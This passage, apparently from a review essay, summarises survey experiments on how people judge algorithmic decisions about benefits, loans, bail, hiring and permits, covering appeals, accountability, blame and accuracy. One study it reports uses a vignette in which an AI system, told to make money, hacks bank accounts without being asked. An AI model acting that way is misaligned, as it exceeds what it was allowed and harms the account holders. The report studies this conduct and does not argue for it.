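Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about Kim, who applies online for a bank loan and is refused a few hours later. In every version, an algorithm assesses the application. The study came out in April 2023, so participants answered before ChatGPT's release or within a few months of it.

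There were 24 versions, and each participant read one. Kim wanted the loan for a house or for a holiday. The bank either explained how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result, or gave no explanation. The process was either fully automated or had an employee who checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low. The versions also differed in what Kim could do about the refusal:

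- **No appeal.** The bank said it had no time for one.
- **Reassessment.** Kim could object and supply new information, and the same system would look at the application again.
- **New decision-maker.** A person with no part in the first decision would decide afresh, using only the information Kim had already given.

Participants answered seven questions about procedural fairness, on a scale from −3 to 3. The appeal explained 14% of the variation left in their average scores after accounting for the other features, which is a large effect by the usual conventions. The employee's checks had no detectable effect (p = 0.95). With about 133 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, but probably not a larger one. The appeal raised scores by about the same amount whether or not the employee made checks.

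Part of the appeal's effect follows almost by definition, because one of the seven questions asked whether the decision could be corrected, and the appeal made by far the most difference on that question. An exploratory analysis, one not planned in advance, shows much weaker results for two other questions.

| Did Kim have... | No appeal | Reassessment | New decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| a voice in the process? | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
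| influence over the outcome? | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

An appeal improved both ratings, but they stayed below zero. On average, participants still thought that Kim had little voice and even less influence.

Review by a new human decision-maker and reassessment by the same system did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness. The human did better on only one of the seven questions, about ethical standards. If people value an appeal because a human hears it, the human should have scored higher overall. However, only reassessment let Kim add information, and participants may have liked that about as much as they liked having a human reviewer, so the two preferences may have cancelled out.

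Yurrita and colleagues did not include a version in which a human alone made the original decision, so their results cannot show whether an appeal narrows the human-AI fairness gap. The results do hint at what people object to. In a preliminary study, 58 people said what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten named the use of AI. Those ten seem to have objected to the decision-maker not being human, but a common complaint was that AI could not judge individual circumstances, which is a doubt about its abilities. In the main study, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had an employee checking decisions.

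### Faster decisions and wrongful refusals

In the welfare study, Dong and colleagues asked people to choose between decision-makers. They surveyed 987 Americans in February 2022 and 1,462 people in Britain in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They ran another experiment with 800 Americans in December 2024.

The two surveys presented AI systems that were usually faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more claims. In the American survey, a public servant took eight weeks. The AI system was one to six weeks faster, and its wrongful rejection rate was 5 to 30 percentage points higher. The British survey concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. A public servant took four weeks, while the AI system was up to three weeks faster and had a wrongful rejection rate up to 20 points higher. For each combination of speed and error rate, participants marked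 their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

On average, saving a week made up for a 2.4-point rise in wrongful rejections in the United States and a 5-point rise in Britain. The wait was eight weeks in the United States and four in Britain, so cutting it by a tenth made up for about 2 points in both countries. This means that the extra speed and the extra errors together left people's preference unchanged, not that people wanted the AI system.

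In Britain, people slightly preferred the public servant when the AI system was exactly as fast and accurate. The average answer was 45.4, where 50 would mean no preference. The difference from 50 is statistically significant but small, at 0.16 standard deviations. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 29 points, so many people felt strongly one way or the other.

People receiving benefits were less willing to let AI decide. Their answers averaged 5.9 points lower than other people's in the United States and 5.7 points lower in Britain, and were lower for every combination of speed and error in both surveys. For each combination, the British participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with that system. They generally said they would lose the most trust over the systems they least wanted.

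The surveys' wording does not seem to have been the main cause of the difference between claimants and non-claimants. It could have contributed because claimants answering for themselves read that they were applying for a benefit, while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was. People may mind a machine less when it decides about someone else, as Longoni and colleagues found in medicine. But about half the participants took the other group's perspective. American non-claimants who imagined applying themselves still scored 6.4 points higher than real claimants, no closer than those who answered as themselves.

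British non-claimants did only a little better, although they earned £0.03 for each guess within five points of the claimants' average. They overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 4.2 points. Those who had claimed another benefit, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess noticeably better. British claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero, while American claimants underestimated it by 4.8 points. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, an earlier version of the paper, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) note that they did not register their analysis of the American survey in advance. They did register their analysis of the British one, and predicted that non-claimants would guess badly.

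The 2024 experiment asked people to choose between pairs of AI systems, so it measures what they want from an AI system, not whether they would prefer a human. Claimants gave accuracy about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half as much weight. The speed result is surprising, since people waiting for money might be expected to care more about it. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may prioritise something that non-claimants fail to recognise. A way to challenge a refusal is an obvious candidate.

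### Adding an appeal to the benefit decision

The British survey had already tested an appeal. Some randomly chosen participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant if they were unhappy with the AI program's decision. These participants took in the information, as they were more likely than the others to say afterwards that an appeal was possible. But it did not significantly change their willingness to let AI decide (β = 0.03, p = 0.21). Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, instead describes a slight increase in trust.

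The coefficient for being a claimant was −0.09, which corresponded to 5.7 points on the 100-point scale. If the appeal coefficient uses the same scaling, 0.03 is about two points, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.07, runs from a drop of less than a point to a rise of more than four. An effect at the top of that range would have mattered, because the average preference for a human at equal speed and accuracy was only 4.6 points. The survey therefore rules out a large effect of the appeal, but not a modest one.

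### How both results can hold

Someone can think that the bank treats Kim better by allowing an appeal and still want a person to make the initial decision. The people who read about Kim judged a single procedure, and nobody asked them whether they would rather have a bank employee decide.

This cannot be the whole explanation. If people cared much about being able to appeal when choosing who should decide, adding an appeal to the AI system's decisions should have shifted their preference at least partly towards the AI system. They may have already assumed they could appeal against any benefit decision, but their later answers count against this, because reading about the appeal changed what they believed.

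The results probably also depend on how each study presented the appeal. The British participants judged 20 combinations in a row. Speed and error varied across these, but each participant saw an appeal either every time or never, so they had reason to pay less attention to it. Participants in Kim's loan study saw one scenario and then had to say whether the decision could be corrected. The British survey may therefore have understated how much people care about an appeal, and Kim's study may have overstated it.

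Claimants may also have reasons not to be reassured by a right to appeal. Someone who has been wrongly refused has to manage without the money until the appeal is decided, and winning does not undo missed rent or a debt taken on while waiting. But if delay were claimants' main worry, we would expect them to have given speed more weight than non-claimants did, and in 2024 they gave it less.

People may doubt that an appeal would succeed. People who read about Kim had similar doubts. They credited the procedure with allowing an appeal but still thought Kim had little influence over the result. Claimants have some grounds for doubt, since Robodebt continued despite tribunal decisions against income averaging. Amsterdam piloted a system called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and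 parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025.

### Does the kind of appeal matter?

If people discount appeals because they expect them to achieve nothing, a better kind of appeal might do more. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested this in a large online experiment that compared different forms of appeal against automated decisions by social media companies to remove posts or suspend accounts. Yurrita and colleagues report that none of these appeals made the decisions seem fairer.

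That conflicts with the result for Kim's loan. The measures may explain part of the difference, because the loan study's fairness score included a question about correction, and an appeal was almost bound to raise scores on that question. Yurrita and colleagues also asked for a single rating of overall fairness, and people who scored the procedure higher tended to rate the whole decision as fairer. This correlation does not establish that the appeal improved the overall rating.

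In an earlier experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, participants compared several kinds of appeal and rated the one that accepted new information as the fairest, explaining that it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. This fits an accountability objection better than an agent objection. Kim's readers did not favour the appeal that accepted new information, perhaps because each of them saw only one kind and could not tell what the others offered.

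However, people generally prefer a human reviewer when asked. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result, and think a human is easier to influence. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This is a correlation with a personality trait, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

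If people prefer a human reviewer because they expect a human to be easier to persuade, they are not objecting to AI for not being human, since they would accept a machine they could persuade just as easily. This preference would also create a problem for agencies. An appeal is supposed to let good evidence change a decision, but a reviewer who also gives way to charm or persistence will treat similar cases differently. People may like such a reviewer for their own appeal, but they would have reason to complain if someone else benefited.

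Real appeals can also fall well short of what a scenario promises, and an appeal form that leads nowhere does not let people contest a decision. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studied users, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, who had tried to recover deleted posts or accounts through the platforms' automated appeals, and found serious gaps in the process.

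Better explanations would not always help either. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it had a "real name" policy. He already had a good idea of what had gone wrong, so an explanation would have told him little.

### What people need in order to contest

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked people what would make an appeal usable. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. They based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed to find illegal holiday rentals, although only nine of the 21 had their rental in the Netherlands, and seven had theirs in Spain. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported a home, the system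 would estimate the probability that the rental was illegal, and officials would decide whether to investigate. Amsterdam had not put the system into use as of January 2024.

Each landlord saw a letter, apparently from their own city, accusing them of renting out their home illegally. The letter was a first warning, but it mentioned penalties of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then received an information sheet about the system. It listed the factors behind the system's estimate with a number for each, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

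All the landlords first wanted to know why the system had picked them out, and the list did not include the reason. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted to hear what he or she had done wrong. Kim's readers rated the bank's information more highly because they had seen a similar list, along with the changes that would have got the loan approved. But they did not have to reply to the bank. The landlords had to answer an accusation, so they needed to know the rule and the evidence that they had broken it, much like the individual reasons in the German refusal letters.

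They would contest different things depending on what had gone wrong. A landlord with a licence could simply produce it. Someone who had never rented out the home would have to prove that they hadn't. Some of them started to question the system itself, but only in this second situation. Robodebt put claimants in a similar position.

Landlords who knew little about AI mostly had no use for details of how the system worked. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to examine the model and how the city had developed it. Some of the others said they might ask an expert to explain the technical information. Publishing that information could therefore help people contest a decision, but many would need someone to interpret it.

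The landlords generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought an AI reviewer could not change the result, and that a human could deal with unclear cases and answer unusual questions. These are doubts about what a machine can do, and a system that visibly changed its decisions in response to evidence might overcome some of them. The landlords also wanted the reviewer to listen and understand their situation, and they might find it harder to believe that a machine was doing so.

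Many of them thought a human reviewer was not enough, because the city would still know far more than they did. They wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could ask questions for them. Some thought a challenge to the system itself would work only if the people it had wrongly accused acted together, since several similar mistakes could reveal a pattern that a single case would not.

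Many of the landlords also thought it unfair to have to correct the machine's mistakes at all. A few wanted compensation for the time an appeal would take. One said that city employees should contest the AI system's result before sending the letter, and another wanted to be heard before receiving a warning. Even an appeal that works well cannot meet these two demands, because it starts only after the accusation.

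All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and a few admitted that they read the information sheet only because the interview required it. A benefit claimant with less education, time and money would probably need even more help to appeal, and could reasonably give little weight to a sentence saying they can.

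## Does it matter who answers for the decision?

An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but only if someone brings it. A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth concerns an AI tool called nH Predict, which allegedly denied patients care that their physicians had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, saying that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

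If the allegation is true, an appeal process existed but hardly affected how the company behaved. Somebody would have to answer for the tool as a whole, and Killoran and Park say the blame could fall on the engineers, the company, the case managers or the AI system itself. Bovens's definition has two roles, an actor who explains and a forum that judges. Researchers have varied who fills each role and measured whom people blame when something goes wrong.

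### Who should explain, and to whom

*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Big Data & Society*) reports a vignette experiment in China that varied who had to explain the use of AI in a public decision (the account giver) and who received the explanation (the account holder). The account giver was the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it, and the account holder was a political leader, an expert or a citizen. The researchers compared how legitimate people thought the nine combinations were.

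People thought it was more legitimate for humans to answer for a decision than for the AI system to do so, and more legitimate for officials to answer for it than developers. They also preferred that whoever answered for the decision answer to citizens rather than to political leaders or experts.

The low rating for the AI system reflects an objection to a machine answering for a decision. This resembles an agent objection, but someone who holds it could still accept a machine making the decision, as long as an official had to defend it. People may also have doubted that a system's account of itself would be true, or wondered what anyone could do to the system if the account was unsatisfactory.

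The preference for officials over developers is easier to understand, because an official can usually explain why the agency relied on the software and can change the result, even though developers may know more about how it works. The landlords Yurrita and colleagues interviewed, for example, wanted to know what they had supposedly done wrong, which is a question for the city to answer.

Both rankings come only from a Chinese sample, and "citizens" might mean something different to people who can vote their leaders out. Any reluctance among respondents to criticise political leaders in a survey can't explain why citizens came out ahead, because it would have raised the leaders' rating.

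### Losses and gains

*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026), published in *Public Administration*, reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China on how the accountability and effectiveness of AI in public decisions affect its perceived legitimacy. Accountability mattered most when the decision imposed a loss, while effectiveness mattered more when it brought a gain.

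That makes sense if people want accountability mainly as protection. Claimants whose benefit arrives early have little reason to ask who approved it, but those whose benefit stops will want to know who is responsible and whether that person can fix it. Chen and colleagues' court stories, the German letters and Kim's loan application all ended badly for the person concerned. If the Chinese result holds elsewhere, those experiments probably measured the value of procedural safeguards when people care about them most.

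This result means that good experiences with one government system may not carry over to another. People might accept an effective system for awarding grants without asking who answers for it, then object when the same agency uses a similar system to recover debts. In the experiments, the way accountability and effectiveness combined also depended on the outcome. That finding is less certain because the three experiments averaged fewer than 400 participants each, which is few for detecting an interaction.

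The finding about losses and gains also comes only from China and concerns decisions by AI. People who lose a benefit because of a human official's decision may be just as keen for that official to answer for it, in which case their objection is about accountability. To find out, researchers would have to vary accountability for a human decision-maker as well.

### Losing control of government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, look at accountability from the position of the public as a whole. They start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone (the principal) delegates a task to another party, human or not (the agent), whom they cannot fully supervise. According to the theory, a government that gives a task to an AI system faces three risks. It may be unable to assess how the system decides, it may become too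 dependent on the system to take the task back, and people may be unable to contest the results.

The researchers tested these ideas on 1,198 people in Britain, in an experiment they reported in May 2025. Each participant read three scenarios, about tax, welfare benefits and assessing risk for bail. In each, either humans or an AI system did the work. The AI scenarios always described benefits such as greater efficiency, and some added a paragraph about one of the three risks. Participants could not move on for 30 seconds, which gave them time to read.

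After each scenario, they rated two statements, one that the country was losing control over important government decisions and the other that anonymous forces made the decisions affecting their lives. The table gives the average on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a stronger sense of having lost control.

| What participants read | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 4.14 |
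| AI does it and brings benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, but government can no longer manage without AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but people cannot fully contest AI decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, but AI decisions are opaque | 5.43 |

Trust in government, however, rose from 3.21 with humans to 3.71 with beneficial AI, but was below the human level when participants read about any of the risks. So the favourable description of AI made people trust the government more and feel less in control of it. The increase in trust is partly due to the questions, because one of the two statements measuring trust was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make it more efficient.

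The increase of 0.36 points in the second row comes closest to an agent objection, since participants had read only good things about the AI system. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI's impersonal nature feels alien to people. But participants could also have assumed, without being told, that AI decisions would be harder to understand or challenge. A phrase like "anonymous forces" also describes a computer system better than an office full of people, regardless of one's opinion of either.

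Adding the paragraph about contestability raised the sense of lost control by another 0.86 points, more than twice the effect of beneficial AI alone, but the other two paragraphs had almost the same effect. In a pre-test with 301 people, each paragraph changed the belief it was about. The one on contestability, for example, lowered agreement that people can effectively challenge a state decision when they feel unfairly treated. The three risks may therefore matter about equally, or participants may have reacted to learning that AI had a serious drawback, in which case another drawback might have worked just as well. The opacity paragraph also mentioned data privacy, which has little to do with whether anyone answers for a decision.

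Discussions of accountability usually give too little attention to dependency. If a department has lost the staff who used to do the work, parliament can't simply order it to stop using a faulty system. Parliament can still question the minister and hear an explanation, but it can't impose the most important consequence. That would be a serious problem even if every claimant could appeal.

After reading about one of the risks, between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI, rather than more or about the same amount. However, no scenario described a human bureaucracy that was opaque, irreplaceable or impossible to challenge. People might feel just as powerless when dealing with officials who never explain themselves and whom nobody can overrule. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike unaccountable AI, but not whether they dislike it more than unaccountable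 humans.

### Whom people blame

Legal scholars and ethicists have worried that officials could escape blame by following an algorithm, and would get extra blame if they overruled one and turned out to be wrong. A judge would then have a strong incentive to do whatever the algorithm recommended. Researchers tested these concerns about blame in two experiments with representative samples of Americans. The first began in June 2021 and had 2,765 participants, and the second, in March 2022, had 1,423.

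Participants read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In the first experiment, the judge either decided alone or had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge accepted, or jail, which the judge rejected. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

Participants blamed the judge more when an algorithm had given advice than when the judge had decided alone. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, blame was about 9 points higher when the judge had followed the algorithm and about 6 points higher when the judge had overruled it. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants blamed the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. The second experiment also found slightly more blame in both cases, but this time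 the differences were not statistically significant.

Many participants seem to have thought that the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement. In a mediation analysis, that belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but this share means little because the extra blame in that experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. The two experiments give no sign that a judge can pass the blame to a machine.

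Results from China suggest the opposite. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors, some time before the article appeared online in October 2024. People blamed government authorities less when AI had made the error than when a human had. They also did so when AI had only assisted with the decision, whereas the American judge in the same position was not blamed less. They blamed the authorities more after learning how deserving the victim was.

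Among these studies of public bodies, only a Chinese sample supports the claim that authorities get less blame for errors made with AI. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people about discrimination by public organisations. Respondents did not hold an organisation less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. The answers probably come from a survey in March and April 2023, which Busuioc and Weißmüller (2025) describe in *On accountability of public agencies*.

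Culture or political systems may explain the difference, but the studies also asked about different things. The American judge was one identifiable person with a duty to decide, while the Chinese authorities were institutions. The Dutch organisations were also institutions, but they had discriminated, which people may find harder to excuse than an ordinary administrative mistake. Separating these explanations would require testing the same scenario in several countries.

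Dutch participants held a public organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. An agency might therefore reduce its share of the blame by buying its software. If people elsewhere share the Chinese participants' views about who should account for a decision, they would still most want to hear from officials, even though buying the software would make those officials seem less responsible.

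### Motives and freedom to act

Research on private companies gives more support to the idea that people react less strongly when an algorithm makes the decision. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, whose participants included technology workers and members of the public. People felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. According to the paper, this was because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions.

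A woman who loses a job to a less qualified man is no better off if the software that rejected her had no views about women. If outrage depends on motives, a company could do the same damage with an algorithm and face less anger. Companies' reputations also improved less from good behaviour when an algorithm was responsible for it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines who is responsible when a person works with an AI system and something goes wrong. Its four studies had about 1,800 participants in total. Each used a story about a mistake or misconduct in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. In the story, an employee worked with either another human or an AI system, and nothing revealed which of the two had caused the problem.

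Participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system. They did so even when they imagined being the employee, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. The researchers attribute this to autonomy. They suggest that people think of an AI system as working within limits that others have set, and so see the human as the one who could have acted differently. That explanation relies on mediation analysis, and the researchers did not preregister their studies.

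An employee in this position may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses the term for cases in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an employee who approves a computer's recommendations may absorb blame that belongs to the people who bought the system or wrote its rules.

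If perceived autonomy matters this much, blame could shift towards machines as they become more independent. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts without being asked to. Participants blamed the AI system more than the user, and about a fifth of their explanations mentioned its autonomy. But people might judge an agency more harshly than they judged this user, who gave a harmless instruction, because an agency chooses to give a system power over claimants.

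Better explanations may not change any of this. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that making an AI system explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. In the German experiment, giving reasons made automated refusals seem much fairer, but a letter can make a decision seem fair without telling people whom to blame.

### Would people take action?

People can hold a decision-maker to account only if they are willing to complain or sue. They might give up if a computer's decision seems too mysterious to fight, or if nobody seems responsible for it. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested this possibility by surveying a representative sample of 5,000 Americans. Expert interviews in 2020 helped shape the survey, so participants must have answered it between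 then and 2023.

All participants read two stories in the same order. In the first, a well-qualified applicant submitted a résumé, took a video interview and did not get the job. Participants were not told whether this was a mistake. In the second, a state agency flagged an unemployed person's claim as potentially fraudulent and denied it, although the person was entitled to the benefit. Michigan had made thousands of such errors between 2013 and 2015 with an automated system called MiDAS. For each story, participants were randomly assigned to read about a human or an algorithm.

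In the hiring story, 65% of participants thought the algorithm's process was unfair, compared with 23% for the human's. In the benefit story, the figures were 70% and 42%. The second gap may be inflated, because some participants had already read about an algorithm rejecting the job applicant. But even among participants who first read about a human, more than 65% thought the algorithm's handling of the benefit claim was unfair.

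Lack of transparency probably accounts for only some of this. In the hiring story, participants were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to call the process "not transparent" when an algorithm decided, depending on their ethnic group, while the gap in perceived unfairness was about 42 points. In the benefit story, the transparency gap was larger, at 13 to 16 points. The unfairness gap in the hiring story also varied by ethnicity, from 45 points among non-Hispanic white participants to 37 points among everyone else.

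Participants then imagined that the decision had been about them and said which actions, if any, they would take. They could choose more than one. The table includes only participants who thought the process was unfair.

| Story and decider | Would do nothing | Would complain or appeal | Would sue | Would join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, human | 57% | 46% | 28% | 42% |
| Hiring, algorithm | 57% | 49% | 25% | 48% |
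| Benefit, human | 33% | 80% | 41% | 56% |
| Benefit, algorithm | 24% | 87% | 43% | 61% |

All the statistically significant differences were towards more action against the algorithm. Participants were more willing to join a class action in both stories, and in the benefit story they were also more willing to complain and less likely to do nothing. Class actions suit automated errors because one faulty rule can harm thousands of people in the same way, as it did in the Robodebt scheme.

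The table leaves out the larger difference, which is that far more people thought the algorithm was unfair in the first place. Of everyone who read that an algorithm had refused the benefit, about 61% thought the process was unfair and would complain, compared with about 33% for the human. For hiring, the figures are roughly 32% and 11%. The groups in the table also differ in makeup. Only the most critical quarter or so of participants called the human recruiter's process unfair, and such people would presumably be especially ready to complain. Yet they were no readier than the much larger group who objected to the algorithm, which suggests that the table understates how strongly an algorithm provokes people to act.

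It is much easier to say you would sue than to do it, and the survey mentioned no lawyers' fees or deadlines. Being willing to sue also achieves little unless a court will find someone liable. Treyger and colleagues infer from their fairness results that using an algorithm is unlikely to protect an organisation in court. But *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, a manuscript on the hiring studies, reports that people were less likely to find a company legally liable when it had discriminated through an algorithm. The RAND stories did not say that anyone had discriminated, so participants had less reason to think about motives. Participants also answered as the injured party, and a juror who has lost nothing may be more forgiving.

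The RAND survey also asked who could make sure that algorithms treat people fairly. Fewer than a quarter of participants had much confidence in the government, while around half had confidence in technology companies, and about the same share in non-governmental scientific organisations. Like the Chinese participants who preferred citizens to political leaders, these Americans did not want to leave the job to those in power. Yet many trusted technology companies, which have an obvious interest in the result.

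### Wanting an answer without wanting to blame

Chinese participants thought accountability mattered most when AI decisions left people worse off, but a different Chinese sample blamed the authorities less when AI made a wrong decision. At first sight, people seem to want someone to be accountable for AI decisions but then excuse that person when the AI is wrong.

Both views can be reasonable, because blame and the duty to explain depend on different things. Blame depends on what an official knew, intended and could have prevented. An official who relied on software that had worked well for years may deserve less blame than a colleague who didn't bother to read the file. But both officials hold the office that made the decision, and both can explain what happened and get it corrected, even if nobody is punished. The RAND participants' readiness to complain fits this, because people who complain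 about a refused benefit mainly want the money.

Lower blame could still weaken accountability in practice. Ministers, journalists and members of parliament pay more attention to a scandal when the public is angry about it, and an agency that expects less anger has less reason to check its system carefully. If the Chinese findings hold more widely, agencies could expect the least blame for using AI in the decisions that people most want someone to answer for. The Dutch results suggest that outsourcing poses more of this danger than automation itself does.

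Most of these experiments varied who explained the decision or measured whom people blamed. They provide much less evidence about what consequences people would consider sufficient. Robodebt's victims got compensation and a public inquiry, but at least one still thought this was not enough without criminal charges.

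## How much of the objection is about errors and outcomes?

A third possible explanation for resistance to AI authority is that people mainly want decisions that are correct, cheap and fast, and expect machines to do worse. Someone who complains about a refused benefit may only want the money, and may not care whether a person or a program refused it, or who answers for the refusal. If this explanation is right, a system that clearly outperformed officials would win most people over even without a hearing or an appeal. Researchers have tested this by telling people how well each decision-maker performs.

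### Visas and parking permits

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in Britain, run from 19 to 23 December 2019. Each participant made five choices between two systems for deciding work visas and five between two systems for deciding residents' parking permits. For parking, some participants read that officials had little discretion because permits depended on where people lived, while others read that officials had a lot because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

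Every system used an algorithm, and the other features varied at random. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each change raised or lowered the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions rise from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Correct decisions rise from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
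| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | – | – |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Government keeps and shares personal data | – | −7 | −8 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| A private company developed the algorithm | −5 | – | – |
| Human share of the decision rises from 0 to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share of the decision rises from 0 to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

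Only one of the six figures for the human share, the +4 for visas, is clearly different from zero. Horvath and colleagues conclude that cost and accuracy mattered more to people than having a human in the loop.

That conclusion depends partly on how much each feature varied. Cost rose tenfold or a hundredfold, and errors fell from one decision in five to one in a hundred. Human involvement varied less than the percentages suggest, because an administrator processed the application in every version, even when the algorithm made "100% of the decision". In Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, where the AI sometimes decided alone, human involvement mattered much more.

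The right to appeal also mattered more than the conclusion about cost and accuracy suggests. Losing it put people off at least as much as cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% attracted them. For parking permits based on need, the right to appeal mattered about as much as cutting errors from 20% to 1%. People who cared only about results would value an appeal for the mistakes it corrects, but an appeal could hardly correct more mistakes than such an accurate algorithm would avoid.

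Participants also rated how fair each system was, and on this measure cost no longer had the largest effect. In all three versions, removing the appeal lowered perceived fairness about as much as the largest rise in cost did. A high price evidently makes people avoid a system more than it makes the system seem unfair. Studies that ask people to choose between systems may therefore overstate how much lower prices and faster decisions would resolve complaints about fairness.

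Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make up for an inaccurate or expensive algorithm, but they found little evidence of this. People valued accuracy about equally whether the algorithm made the whole decision or a quarter of it. However, the experiment included no system run entirely by humans, so it cannot measure the preference for a human over a machine.

### Switching between a human and an algorithm

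Bambauer and Risch (2022) offered people that choice directly in *Worse Than Human?*. They collected 3,971 usable responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk and published the results some months before ChatGPT's release. Each participant imagined one of four decisions: who wins a coffee shop gift card, whether to fine a driver for not fully stopping at a stop sign, whether to grant a bank loan, or who gets into a clinical trial of a promising treatment.

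The survey randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm, then described both and let the participant switch. Each decider's error rate was high, low or unknown. The algorithm either matched the human on price and speed or did better. In the traffic case, for example, the fine was either $250 from both, or $200 from the algorithm and $300 from the judge.

*When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch's Brookings summary of their study, reports that 52.2% of participants chose the algorithm. That overall figure is a poor measure of what people prefer, because the algorithm was sometimes cheaper or faster and never more expensive or slower. When price and speed were equal, 38% chose the algorithm. The share was 47% when the algorithm was faster and 57% when it was cheaper but no faster. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the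 other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate one.

A lower price led some people to accept poor accuracy. Only 26% chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a human whose error rate they did not know, but that rose to 42% when the algorithm was cheaper. Across all the scenarios in which the algorithm had the better price, 39% still chose the human, which for drivers meant risking a fine $100 higher.

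Participants also tended to keep the decider the survey had assigned them. Of those assigned the algorithm, 62% kept it, compared with 58% of those assigned the human. If people strongly disliked machines, many more should have switched away from the algorithm than from the human.

Bambauer and Risch found that people leaned more towards a human as the stakes rose. In the traffic case 56% chose the human, while for the gift card 56% chose the algorithm. But the bank loan doesn't fit this pattern, since 58% chose the algorithm. Hope of leniency may explain the traffic result instead. The driver had slowed down without quite stopping, "in the same way that most drivers do", and might reasonably hope that a judge would be more lenient than an algorithm that applied the rule correctly. Some people may therefore want a human because they expect a human to make a mistake in their favour.

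Bambauer and Risch did not vary reasons, appeals or who would answer for an error, so we cannot tell from the choices whether people object to AI because it is not human or because it is unaccountable.

### Accuracy and equal treatment

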